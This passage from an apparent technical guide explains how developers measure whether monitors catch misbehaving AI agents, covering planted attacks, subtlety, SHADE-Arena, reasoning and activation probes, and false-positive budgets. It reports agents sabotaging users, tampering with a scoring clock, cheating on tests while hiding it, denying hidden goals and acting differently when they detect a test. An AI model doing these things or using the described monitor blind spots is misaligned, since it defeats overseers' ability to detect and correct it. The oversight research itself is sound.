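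The natural cases aren't a perfect standard either, because the searches could find only cheating that left a trace. Even so, monitors missed some obvious examples. In one run, an agent altered the scoring program's clock to make its code seem faster, and o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0.

METR warns that many staged examples are obvious and that models might hide their intentions better under other conditions, so accuracy on MALT may overstate accuracy in practice. METR considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. MALT is still useful for finding faults in a monitor, but it does not establish how well results on staged cases predict results on natural ones.

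### When a model recognises the test

A test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. In a post on how it measures alignment, published after its GPT-6.2 system cards, OpenAI writes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them.

A live agent used to make planted cases may attack differently, or not at all, if it suspects a test. In one of METR's runs, an agent considered whether to hand over a password, inferred from a file's location that the task was simulated, and handed it over.

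Models don't always behave better when they know that someone is checking. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of just doing the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a warning for a puzzle might try to get around it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each one would misbehave.

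The monitor is usually a language model too and could react to the same cues, though OpenAI's findings don't cover that. This might raise measured recall if the monitor flags transcripts because they look like safety tests, or lower it if the monitor passes a staged theft as harmless. A developer can check for the first effect using the benign twins, which contain the same artificial cues without the harm. If the monitor flags them much more often than real innocent transcripts of similar work, it is probably reacting to the cues. To check for both effects, the developer can remove the cues from a random half of the planted cases and compare recall on the two halves.

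Starting from real work removes some cues but not all of them. OpenAI has models continue from real conversations with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the tools using a snapshot of the files and the recorded outputs. Inconsistencies in the simulated outputs can still reveal the test. A planted set that passed every check therefore needs new checks when the developer adopts a newer model as the monitor.

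### Planting attacks that are harder than real ones

A developer might argue that likeness is unnecessary as long as the planted attacks are harder to catch than any real attack. If the monitor flags 65% of them, it should flag at least 65% of real ones. The reasoning is valid, and it is attractive because nobody has to know exactly what real attacks look like. But "harder" has to be true for every kind of attack that matters, as these invented figures show:

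| Kind of attack | Recall on planted cases | Recall on real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 70% | 90% |
| Sabotaged code | 60% | 75% |
| Misleading reports | 65% | 40% |

The planted attacks are harder than the real ones in two of the three rows, and average recall on them is 65% if each kind is equally common. If half of the real cases are misleading reports and the rest are split evenly, recall on real cases is only 61%. The 65% figure is too high to be a lower bound because the developer misjudged one kind of attack. A kind the developer never thought of would have the same effect.

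Research on software faults partly supports the argument. Andrews and his co-authors found that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, so a detection rate on those faults would probably have underestimated the rate on real ones. But tests could catch every mutant, including the most difficult, and still miss some of the 63 real faults that no obvious mutant could represent.

The planted attacks must also be harder for the monitor, which people are poor at judging. A theft spread over 300 steps may exhaust a human reader but be easy for a model that processes every step equally thoroughly. In the *StepShield* tests described earlier, one set of transcripts was artificially easy for a detector that used text patterns and hard for one that used a language model. The contractors who inserted bugs to test CriticGPT used a better method by trying the bugs on the critic itself.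 But this showed only that their bugs were harder than others they might have inserted.

Attacks that a specialist designs to expose weaknesses may be no harder to catch than real misconduct. Auto mode's monitor missed a smaller share of Apollo Research's attacks than of the real overeager actions, although the harms were different and there were few real actions. An openly malicious attack may be easier to recognise than a well-meaning agent deleting the wrong files.

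A developer who wants to claim a lower bound should therefore list the kinds of attack it covers. For each kind with natural examples, the developer should check that the monitor catches those examples more often than the planted ones. For kinds with no natural examples, the claim depends on an argument that real attacks would be easier to catch, which the developer should publish with the figure. A valid bound may also be too low to be useful. If a monitor catches 20% of extremely difficult planted attacks, its recall on real attacks could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, which is too wide a range for deciding whether an agent is safe to run.

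## How recall changes with subtlety and with what the monitor can see

A developer can learn more by planting attacks at several levels of difficulty than by planting only very hard ones. Much of the difficulty comes from subtlety, meaning how little evidence of harm an attack leaves in what the monitor reads. Recall usually falls as attacks get subtler, and the developer needs to know how fast.

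### Measuring subtlety

People disagree about which attacks are "subtle", so it is better to record things that anyone can check:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Size of the harmful change | Number of lines or actions someone would have to remove to undo the harm |
| Distance from the task | Number of files, tools and recipients in the planted case that its benign twin never uses |
| Innocent explanation | Share of reviewers who, shown only the harmful part, can think of a plausible legitimate reason for it |
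| Spread | Fewest steps a reader has to see together to recognise the harm |

The sabotaged electricity program from earlier is subtle on most of these. The harm is one line in a file the agent had to edit anyway, and a reviewer might assume that building 7 has solar panels. But it has no spread, because that line alone is enough to show that the total is wrong.

A small change can do serious damage, since one line can delete a database. The developer should keep the damage the same at every level of subtlety. Otherwise, a monitor that gives low scores to trivial harms will look as if it is missing subtle ones.

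In attacks that people write, the four measures are usually correlated, because an author who wants to be subtle will make the change small and keep it close to the task. The developer then can't tell which measure lowers recall. One solution is to pick a low and a high value for each measure and build cases for all 16 combinations. With 15 cases per combination, or 240 in total, the developer can compare 120 low cases with 120 high cases for each measure. If recall is around 70%, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about 12 points. The design can also reveal joint effects. For example, spreading the harm over many steps might matter only when each step has an innocent explanation.

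The developer should assign the subtlety levels before running the monitor. If the levels were based on the monitor's scores, recall would automatically fall from one level to the next. Checking the labels can also distort recall. If a model reads the finished cases and discards those in which it finds no harm, it will remove the subtlest ones, and a monitor that misses the same kinds of cases will look better than it is. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* avoided this by telling the checking model which attack to expect, so that it only had to confirm that the attack was there.

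### Why one average hides the fall

Here are two invented monitors with the same false-positive rate:

| Level of subtlety | Share of planted cases | Recall of monitor A | Recall of monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most obvious) | 40% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| 4 (subtlest) | 10% | 25% | 73% |
| All cases | 100% | 81% | 81% |

The two monitors have the same average recall, but monitor B catches almost three times as many of the subtlest attacks. The average also depends on the mix of subtlety levels the developer chose. If the shares were reversed, with 40% of cases at level 4 and 10% at level 1, monitor A's average recall would be 56% and monitor B's would be 77%.

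On MonitoringBench, every monitor tested caught a smaller share of attacks after the benchmark's designers refined them, so a single catch rate means little unless readers know how hard the attacks were. Developers should therefore publish recall as a curve, with a point for each level of subtlety and the number of cases behind each point. Readers who expect real attacks to be subtle can then check recall at that end of the curve.

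### Sabotage and monitoring in SHADE-Arena

*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can sabotage their users and how well other models detect it. It has 17 pairs of tasks, each combining an ordinary main task with a harmful side task in the same simulated environment. In one pair, the main task is to work out from a user's emails how much she owes her friends and pay them, and the side task is to send $5,000 to an outsider. In another, the main task is to update the spam filters of ten employees, and the side task is to add a rule that deletes messages about unrecognised logins. Main tasks take about 25 turns to complete on average, and some environments hold more than 100,000 tokens of emails, documents and other data.

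The agent gets both tasks and a private scratchpad to reason in. The monitor reads the transcript without the scratchpad, isn't told what the side task is, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. To test the agents, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the monitor and counted a score of 80 or more as a catch, which gave a false-positive rate of about 1% for most agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed both tasks without being caught in 27% of its runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15%. A run also failed if the agent failed at either task, so these figures aren't miss rates. The strongest agents succeeded in over half of their runs on the easiest task pairs and almost never on the hardest.

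Kutasov and colleagues tested the monitors on a mix of innocent transcripts and completed sabotage by the same two agents. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), the same measure as the AUROC in METR's results. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.87, but using it to catch 80% of the sabotage would have meant a false-positive rate of over 20%.

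Human readers had an AUC of only 0.65, even though they spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. They read just 32 transcripts, 20 of them bad. On the same 32, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an AUC of 0.86, DeepSeek's R1 0.74 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.72. Gemini's lead over people was therefore 0.07, compared with 0.22 in the headline figures, and with so few transcripts a gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Claude's lead of 0.21 is more convincing.

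Kutasov and colleagues also took the private scratchpad away from the three best agents, so that the monitor could see everything they wrote. The agents then succeeded at sabotage significantly less often and evaded the monitor less often. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that monitoring an agent's chain of thought may be effective. But losing the scratchpad also made the agents worse at sabotage. They made small mistakes, such as copying a key incorrectly, and referred to the side task more openly. So the experiment doesn't show how much recall would rise if a monitor could read the scratchpad of an agent that still had one. Measuring that requires giving the monitor the same transcripts with and without the reasoning, as METR did with MALT.

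In another of their experiments, they gave agents a plan for a subtle attack that was known to work. The resulting attacks were easier for monitors to catch overall. The agents had often misunderstood the plan or left clear evidence, but monitors rarely caught the attacks that carried it out well. A developer should therefore grade the subtlety of the transcript the agent produced, not of the plan.

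### Newer models and the limits of AUC

Newer monitors have scored much higher on SHADE-Arena. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested text monitors that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios. The best had an AUROC of 0.977. The paper also tested probes, small classifiers that read an agent's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). The best probe reached 0.987.

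These scores aren't comparable with the 0.87 from 2025, because the agents and scenarios were different and Hollinsworth and colleagues scored individual steps instead of whole transcripts. They also counted as bad every step after the side task began, even harmless ones. The monitor could see the earlier steps, so one obvious theft could raise its score on many later steps.

An AUROC close to 1 can also go with poor recall at a false-positive rate that a company could live with. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the same detectors on BashArena, a larger set of agent tasks:

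| Agent | Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 51% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Probe | 0.972 | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | Probe | 0.991 | 92% |

With Qwen as the agent, the two AUROCs differ by 0.004, but the probe catches twice as many bad steps. AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all innocent steps, while a company will only use strict thresholds. A curve of recall by subtlety should therefore show recall at a stated false-positive rate instead of AUROC. The probe had no such advantage on SHADE-Arena runs by Kimi K3, where GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of bad steps at this false-positive rate and the best probe flagged 64.5%.

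Some monitors did badly because they refused to score some steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 16% of Qwen's steps on SHADE-Arena. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave each refusal the highest possible suspicion score. Because the monitor refused 4.8% of the innocent steps, no threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to 1%. Its recall at that rate was therefore recorded as zero, which is weak evidence of how well it recognises sabotage. Treating refusals as "not flagged" would have removed these false alarms but counted the refused bad steps as misses. The scoring rules need to specify how refusals are treated.

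### A ceiling on recall

A monitor can't catch harm that leaves no trace in what it reads. Suppose 30% of sabotaged runs produce visible transcripts that are indistinguishable from those of innocent runs. The monitor will flag those at the same rate as innocent transcripts, so with a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall can't exceed 70% + 0.3 × 1%, or 70.3%.

In general,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ D,

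where D is the total variation distance between bad and innocent cases, as the monitor sees them. D is the largest gap in frequency that any yes-or-no test of the visible material could find between the two groups. It is 0 if the groups look identical and 1 if some test separates them perfectly.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested the extreme case with artificial transcripts in which D was zero. Monitors that read one transcript at a time were right 49.6–50.3% of the time, whether it was 2 turns long or 64. A cleverer monitor wouldn't have done any better. The only way to raise this ceiling is to give the monitor more to read or more ways to check:

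| What the monitor gets | What it can add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | Quick detection of openly harmful commands | Misses harm that exists only in a sequence |
| The whole record of actions and outputs | Links between distant steps | Long records are harder to judge |
| Actions and chain of thought | Stated plans and reasons for ambiguous actions | The agent may leave its real reasons out |
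| Activations | Signs that the agent knows a statement is false | Requires access to the model's internals |
| Tools to investigate | Facts missing from the transcript | Extra time and cost for every case |

How subtle an attack is depends partly on what the monitor can see. A deletion that looks like routine tidying in the list of commands is obvious to a monitor that can also read the agent's reasoning, where the agent has written "this removes the evidence".

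### Reading the agent's reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, as evidence that seeing an agent's reasoning often improves monitoring substantially. It also cites studies in which models left out things that had influenced their answers, or cheated without mentioning it. METR's results on MALT, described earlier, were similarly mixed.

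*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* deliberately withheld the model's reasoning from its monitors. It argues that written reasoning may not reflect how the model really decides, that training can make it illegible, and that future models may not write it out at all. These are good reasons to measure how well a monitor does without the reasoning, but weaker reasons never to use it, because a monitor can read the reasoning along with the rest of the transcript, and a developer can report recall with and without it.

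*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that the chain of thought only has to let an observer see what the model used it to think about, not give a complete account of how the model reached its decision. On this view, it doesn't matter if a model solves a harmless problem in a way it never writes down. Monitoring fails if the model writes no reasoning, or writes it in a form that nobody else can understand.

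Researchers call this property monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two parts that a language model can grade: legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks.

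Anwar and colleagues graded both parts from 0 to 4 and combined them as

monitorability = √(legibility × coverage).

Reasoning that is perfectly clear (4) but leaves out most of the important steps (1) scores only 2. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, which makes a model cheaper to run. Its average score on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training it further to give more informative reasoning recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length.

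Nobody can convert a drop from 3.79 to 3.48 into a drop in recall, because the questions involved no misconduct. A model could explain its chemistry fully but leave out its reasons for stealing a password. Emmons and colleagues say that their measure describes how models reason by default, and that developers still need separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor. The scores are most useful as an early warning. If monitorability falls after a change in training, the developer should repeat the planted tests, because recall measured on the old model may no longer apply.

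Another experiment by Anwar and colleagues measured recall directly, using a small coding model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so it was useless for detecting cheating. After the extra training, the same monitor flagged 37.4% of the cheating solutions and 3.9% of the others. The model also cheated in 27% of cases instead of 86%, so the two recall figures come from different sets of cheats. Still, only the agent had changed, so a developer can't treat recall as a fixed property of a monitor that reads reasoning.

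### Reading activations

Probes can sometimes distinguish cases that are identical as text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They compared one model's false denials with another model's truthful denials of the same goal. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading them had no basis for telling them apart. In their main example, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

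The researchers trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to know was false, such as misreporting the result of a command. To use a probe as a monitor, they added a question after each of the agent's steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answers "No" and "Yes" separately and compared the probe's scores for the two. If "No" looks much more like a lie than "Yes" does, the probe flags the step.

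This method can only detect what the model represents as false. One of the models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. In sessions with business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. In sessions with free users, where the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in those sessions the model in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. Testing a probe in harmless conversations may therefore reveal nothing about what the model would do in others.

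Probes can also fail on data unlike their training examples, and they require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. For developers with that access, running a probe takes far less compute than having a second large model read every transcript.

### One step, the whole transcript or an investigation

A monitor that reads single actions misses harm that is spread over a sequence, while one that reads everything at the end may overlook a harmful step in a long record. Kutasov and colleagues tried a compromise with GPT-4o, in which the monitor scored the whole conversation so far after every turn and they took the highest score from the last 20% of turns. Detection improved slightly, but the monitor rated many more transcripts as highly suspicious. Rewriting its instructions helped more. They concluded that extra money was better spent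 on asking the monitor several times at the end and averaging its scores.

These results apply to a monitor that reads finished work. A monitor that has to block a harmful action must decide before the work is finished, so the developer should test it on the partial record it would have at that point.

Tools matter most when the transcript doesn't contain the decisive fact. In the electricity example, a monitor that only reads the code has to notice one odd line. A monitor that can run the program could add up the meter readings for building 7 and find that the total is 10% too low. A fair test has to provide a working copy of the files and data, because otherwise the monitor's checks will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The developer should also run the monitor without tools on the same cases. If recall rises only on cases the tools can settle directly, such as wrong totals, the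 developer shouldn't expect the same gain on misleading emails.

### Longer transcripts

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length with their planted payment violations. They padded the transcripts with email and file searches to six lengths, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed the violation near the beginning, in the middle or near the end, and had seven Claude models score each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Their main measure was the suspicion gap:

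suspicion gap = mean score of bad transcripts − mean score of benign twins.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap narrowed as transcripts got longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored the innocent versions higher than the bad ones, which Yang and colleagues call paranoia.

If a monitor scores everything in a long transcript as more suspicious, it will flag more of the bad cases, and recall at a fixed threshold may rise. A developer who measured only recall could easily overlook this problem, because it shows up only in the scores of the benign twins.

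Some of the collapse may be due to artificial padding. For two of the four kinds of violation, the inserted searches made up about a tenth of the text or less in transcripts of 20,000–30,000 tokens, but almost half in the next length group. Transcripts with a third kind of violation, a forbidden payment split into several smaller ones, provide a partial check because insertions never exceeded about 10% of their text. The gap collapsed there too, which suggests that length itself, or something that comes with it, makes detection harder. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess at least 80% of the split payments at every length, which makes the results for this category harder to interpret.

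Yang and colleagues largely restored the gap by dividing the work between two models. The first extracted the relevant facts from the transcript into a short ledger, and the second judged only the ledger. For most kinds of violation, the gap in the longest transcripts rose above 1.5 points. But they gave the first model separate instructions on what to look for with each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to find suspicious behaviour. Part of the improvement probably comes from those specific instructions, which a company wouldn't have for an unexpected kind of attack.

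The effect of length also differs between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* gave seven monitors a pair of transcripts to compare, along with a rule, so that detection was possible. Their average performance declined smoothly from 2 turns to 64, but no individual monitor's did. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. Developers therefore have to measure recall by length for the monitor they use. Naturally long transcripts, with small edits to plant the harm, are better for this than short ones padded with searches.

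### Weak monitors and strong agents

A company may want a small model to monitor a more capable agent, because having a large model read everything is expensive, and some evidence suggests that this can work. After Kutasov and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 70 transcripts from seven of their task pairs, it matched or approached more capable OpenAI models on the other pairs. On BashArena, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.866 for Nemotron-3 Ultra monitoring its own runs.

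However, a monitor seems to need a minimum level of ability to benefit from such help. The same training did not improve GPT-4o-mini, which Kutasov and colleagues suspect was too weak to learn from such complex transcripts. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 improved little on the harder kinds of violation even when it had a ledger.

Probes partly avoid this trade-off because the strong agent does most of the processing and the probe only reads the result. At a 1% false-positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the same type of probe caught 14% of bad steps by the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 73% of those by the largest. A small text monitor, by contrast, would probably fall further behind as agents improve.

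A developer choosing between a cheap monitor and an expensive one should compare them at each level of subtlety, at the same false-positive rate. If the cheap one behaves like monitor A in the invented table, its average recall over mostly obvious attacks will make it look like good value, even though it misses three-quarters of the attacks a capable agent would be most likely to attempt.

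## Setting a false-positive budget

Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate requires choosing that rate. The choice matters because a monitor can reach any recall, even 100%, if it is allowed to flag enough innocent cases.

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested fraud detectors for AI agents that spend money. On four kinds of misconduct that can show up in an agent's reasoning, a language model caught 26% of cases on average, and a detector based on text patterns caught 20%. But the language model also flagged 13.3% of innocent cases, while the pattern-based detector flagged none. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Srivastava and Paul also set another group of detectors to four false-positive budgets. The catch rate a company could quote for the same software depended on the budget. Across all kinds of fraud, the detectors caught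 26% of cases with a budget of 1%, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%.

### From reviewers' time to a rate

The budget starts with the number of alerts that people can read. Suppose a company has four reviewers who each spend five hours a day on alerts and need 12 minutes for each one. They can read 100 alerts a day. If the company's agents take a million actions a day, almost all of them innocent, then

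allowed false-positive rate = alerts that reviewers can read / innocent cases = 100 / 1,000,000,

or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that 10 of the million actions are bad and the monitor flags 60% of them at this rate. The reviewers receive about 100 false alarms and 6 real ones, so 6 of 106 alerts are real. The precision formula from the first section gives the same answer:

precision = (0.6 × 0.00001) / (0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 5.7%.

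The six real alerts also take up reviewers' time, but Pramod and colleagues note that when misuse is rare, a limit on all flagged cases is effectively the same as a limit on false alarms. They also observe that in practice review capacity, rather than a precision target, sets the rate. This is sensible because a company can count its reviewers' hours but doesn't know its base rate of misuse.

The same workload can correspond to very different false-positive rates, depending on whether the team counts actions or transcripts. If the million actions belong to 5,000 transcripts and a reviewer can read a whole transcript in 12 minutes, the team has time to review 100 innocent transcripts that were flagged, or 2% of the total. Anyone who copies a budget from another company needs to know whether it applies to actions or transcripts.

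Sometimes the affordable number of reviews is close to zero. In the payment data that Srivastava and Paul used, the median payment was $0.007. They assumed that a human review costs $1, which is 143 times as much. Running their detectors on the test traffic would have cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the system would have cost more than the payments were worth. They conclude that for such small sums, a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing individual payments.

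### The left end of the ROC curve

A monitor that returns scores has a different recall and false-positive rate at every threshold. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots them all, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical one. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Lowering the threshold moves the monitor to the right along the curve, which raises recall but also produces more false alarms. Here are five points for an invented monitor that reads the million actions above:

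| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 91% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 70 | 1% | 86% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 75% | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 97 | 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 5.7% |
| 99 | 0.001% | 43% | 10 | 30% |

Four reviewers can handle the workload in only the last two rows. These points would lie in the leftmost ten-thousandth of a graph of the whole curve, so they would be visible only with a logarithmic axis.

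The AUROC hardly reflects this part of the curve. A monitor that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 0.1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.999 and be useless to this company. Researchers often report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but even that rate would send the four reviewers 10,000 false alarms a day. That rate may suit a monitor that judges whole transcripts, or one whose flags go to another filter.

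### The base-rate argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are break-ins.

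A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66% on this network. If its recall fell to 70%, precision would still be 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision would be about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. He collected published results for other detectors, and several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his network could tolerate.

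The same calculation changes the meaning of a good published result for an AI monitor. In the *StepShield* tests, the language model that judged each step had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Felicia and colleagues calculated its precision for a base rate of 8.1%. Here is their figure with two lower base rates:

| Share of runs that are bad | Precision |
|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 15% |
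| 0.1% | 1.7% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read about 59 false alarms for each true alarm. To get back to 60% precision with no loss of recall, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06%, almost 90 times lower. The current 5.6% rate is a rough estimate, based on 6 false alarms in 108 clean transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%, which would put precision between 42% and 76% even at the 8.1% base rate.

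A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Reading 106 alerts a day would be worthwhile if it uncovered six cases of serious sabotage. Axelsson's argument depends on how people react to false alarms, and he was thinking of a single security officer with other duties. A team that only reviews alerts may tolerate more false alarms.

### Fixing the threshold on innocent traffic

To turn the budget into a threshold, the developer runs the monitor on innocent cases, ranks their scores and picks a threshold that only the allowed share exceeds. Pramod and colleagues point out that a threshold set on innocent traffic alone keeps the false-positive rate the same however common misuse is. The developer then runs the planted cases and reports recall at that threshold.

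A rate of 1 in 10,000 takes a lot of innocent cases to establish. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that none of n independent innocent cases exceeds the threshold is (1 − f)ⁿ. For the developer to be confident that the rate is no higher than f, that chance has to be small. With δ as the acceptable risk of being wrong,

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − f).

To cap the false-positive rate at f = 1 in 10,000 with at most a δ = 5% risk of exceeding the cap, a developer needs at least n = 29,956 innocent cases. The formula comes from *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), which describes a way to cap one kind of error while keeping the other as low as possible. A developer with fewer innocent cases has to accept a higher false-positive rate or a greater risk of exceeding the cap.

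With only 29,956 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score that any innocent case received, so one freakish transcript could push it up and reduce recall. A larger sample avoids this:

| Innocent cases | Most that may exceed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 29,956 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 83 |

These limits are lower than the expected 10 and 100 to leave a margin for chance variation. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the guarantee depends only on the cap, the number of innocent cases and the rank of the score chosen as the threshold, so it works with any monitor that produces scores.

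But the cases have to be independent. Thirty thousand actions from 150 long runs give far less information than 30,000 actions from separate runs, because a monitor that scores one action in a run as suspicious tends to score the others that way too. They must also be cases that nobody used to build the monitor. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found that a threshold set on the episodes used to train its detector did not transfer to new ones. Choosing the threshold on the test cases is also a mistake. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate innocent cases instead, the rate at which their monitors flagged one group of attacks at the right time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

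Some monitors can't meet a given budget at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 2% of innocent cases, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 2%. Pramod and colleagues had a budget of 10%, but on prompt injections one monitor's lowest achievable rate was 63% and another's was 86%. Srivastava and Paul aimed to block no more than 1% of innocent sessions, but they blocked 1.5% and 1.9% in two of three repetitions because the next higher threshold would have blocked nothing. Running the monitor several times on each case and averaging its scores gives more possible thresholds, though it doesn't help with innocent cases that get the top score every time.

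### Why laboratory traffic gives the wrong threshold

Innocent transcripts made for a test are usually tidier than real ones, which can contain confusing user instructions and strange system errors. Suppose that, as a result, 1 in 10,000 innocent test transcripts scores above 97, but 30 in 10,000 innocent real ones do. A threshold of 97 would then flag 30 times as many innocent transcripts as planned. The developer would have to raise the threshold, and the recall measured at 97 would no longer apply.

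Testing a detector on the same innocent traffic used to train it can hide false alarms that new traffic would trigger. In DARPA's tests of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but false alarms did not increase correspondingly. Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks, but not the background traffic, between the training and test data. He couldn't check because he didn't have the data.

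Benign twins can cause the opposite error. A monitor will probably flag them more often than ordinary work, so a threshold set on them would be too strict. The threshold should come from a random sample of real traffic.

Real traffic may contain a few unnoticed bad cases. Only the highest-scoring cases affect the threshold, so reviewers need to read only those and remove any that are actually bad. The developer should repeat the whole exercise when the agents, the monitor or the work changes. A company that reviews transcripts afterwards can use a simpler method and read the 100 highest-scoring cases each day. This keeps the workload constant, but on a day with hundreds of attacks, most of them would go unread.

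### Extrapolating to rates too low to measure

A developer with 10,000 innocent cases can measure recall fairly well at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% but not at 0.01%. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has found that the ROC curve tends towards a straight line at low false-positive rates if both axes use a logit scale. The logit of a proportion p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

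and it stretches out the regions near 0 and 1, so that the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%. A straight line on this scale means

logit(recall) = a + s·logit(false-positive rate),

where a and s are constants for a particular monitor and set of attacks. The line is exact if the scores of innocent and bad cases both follow logistic distributions, which look like normal distributions with heavier tails.

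Two measured points are enough to draw the line. The invented monitor in the table of thresholds has 86% recall at a 1% false-positive rate and 75% at 0.1%. The logits of these recalls are 1.82 and 1.10, so the logit falls by about 0.7 for each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate. At 0.01% it would be about 0.4, or 60% recall. A straight line on linear axes would have predicted 74%. The method lets a developer compare monitors at realistic rates without scoring hundreds of thousands of transcripts. It doesn't give the threshold for the 0.01% rate, so the developer still needs a large innocent sample before using the monitor on live work.

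The extrapolation can fail when a rare kind of innocent work looks just like an attack. Suppose one transcript in 5,000 comes from the company's own security staff, who break into its systems on purpose, and the monitor gives these the maximum score. A sample of 10,000 contains about two of them, too few to bend the line at 0.1%. But no threshold could bring the false-positive rate below 0.02%, so the predicted 60% recall at 0.01% could not be reached. The extrapolation can also fail when half of the attacks are obvious and half are subtle. The curve may look straight while the threshold falls among one group's scores, then bend when the threshold reaches the other group's.

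Coarse scores can also make extrapolation unreliable, as the four results from Srivastava and Paul illustrate. A logit line through their recall at budgets of 10% and 20% predicts 3.5% recall at a budget of 1%, while a line through the results at 5% and 20% predicts 21%. They measured 26%. The prediction can therefore depend heavily on which two points the developer picks. These results aren't a fair test of Redwood's finding, because 5–20% is far from the low end of the curve and the actual false-positive rates were often below the budgets. A reasonable precaution is to fit the line to several points, extrapolate by no more than a factor of ten, and check the prediction against a larger sample when one is available.

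### Filters in stages

A company can afford a noisy monitor if a more careful one checks its flags before anyone acts on them. The stages' false-positive rates multiply in the same way as their recall, as long as the second stage's rates refer only to cases that the first has flagged. Auto mode works this way, and Anthropic published results for each stage:

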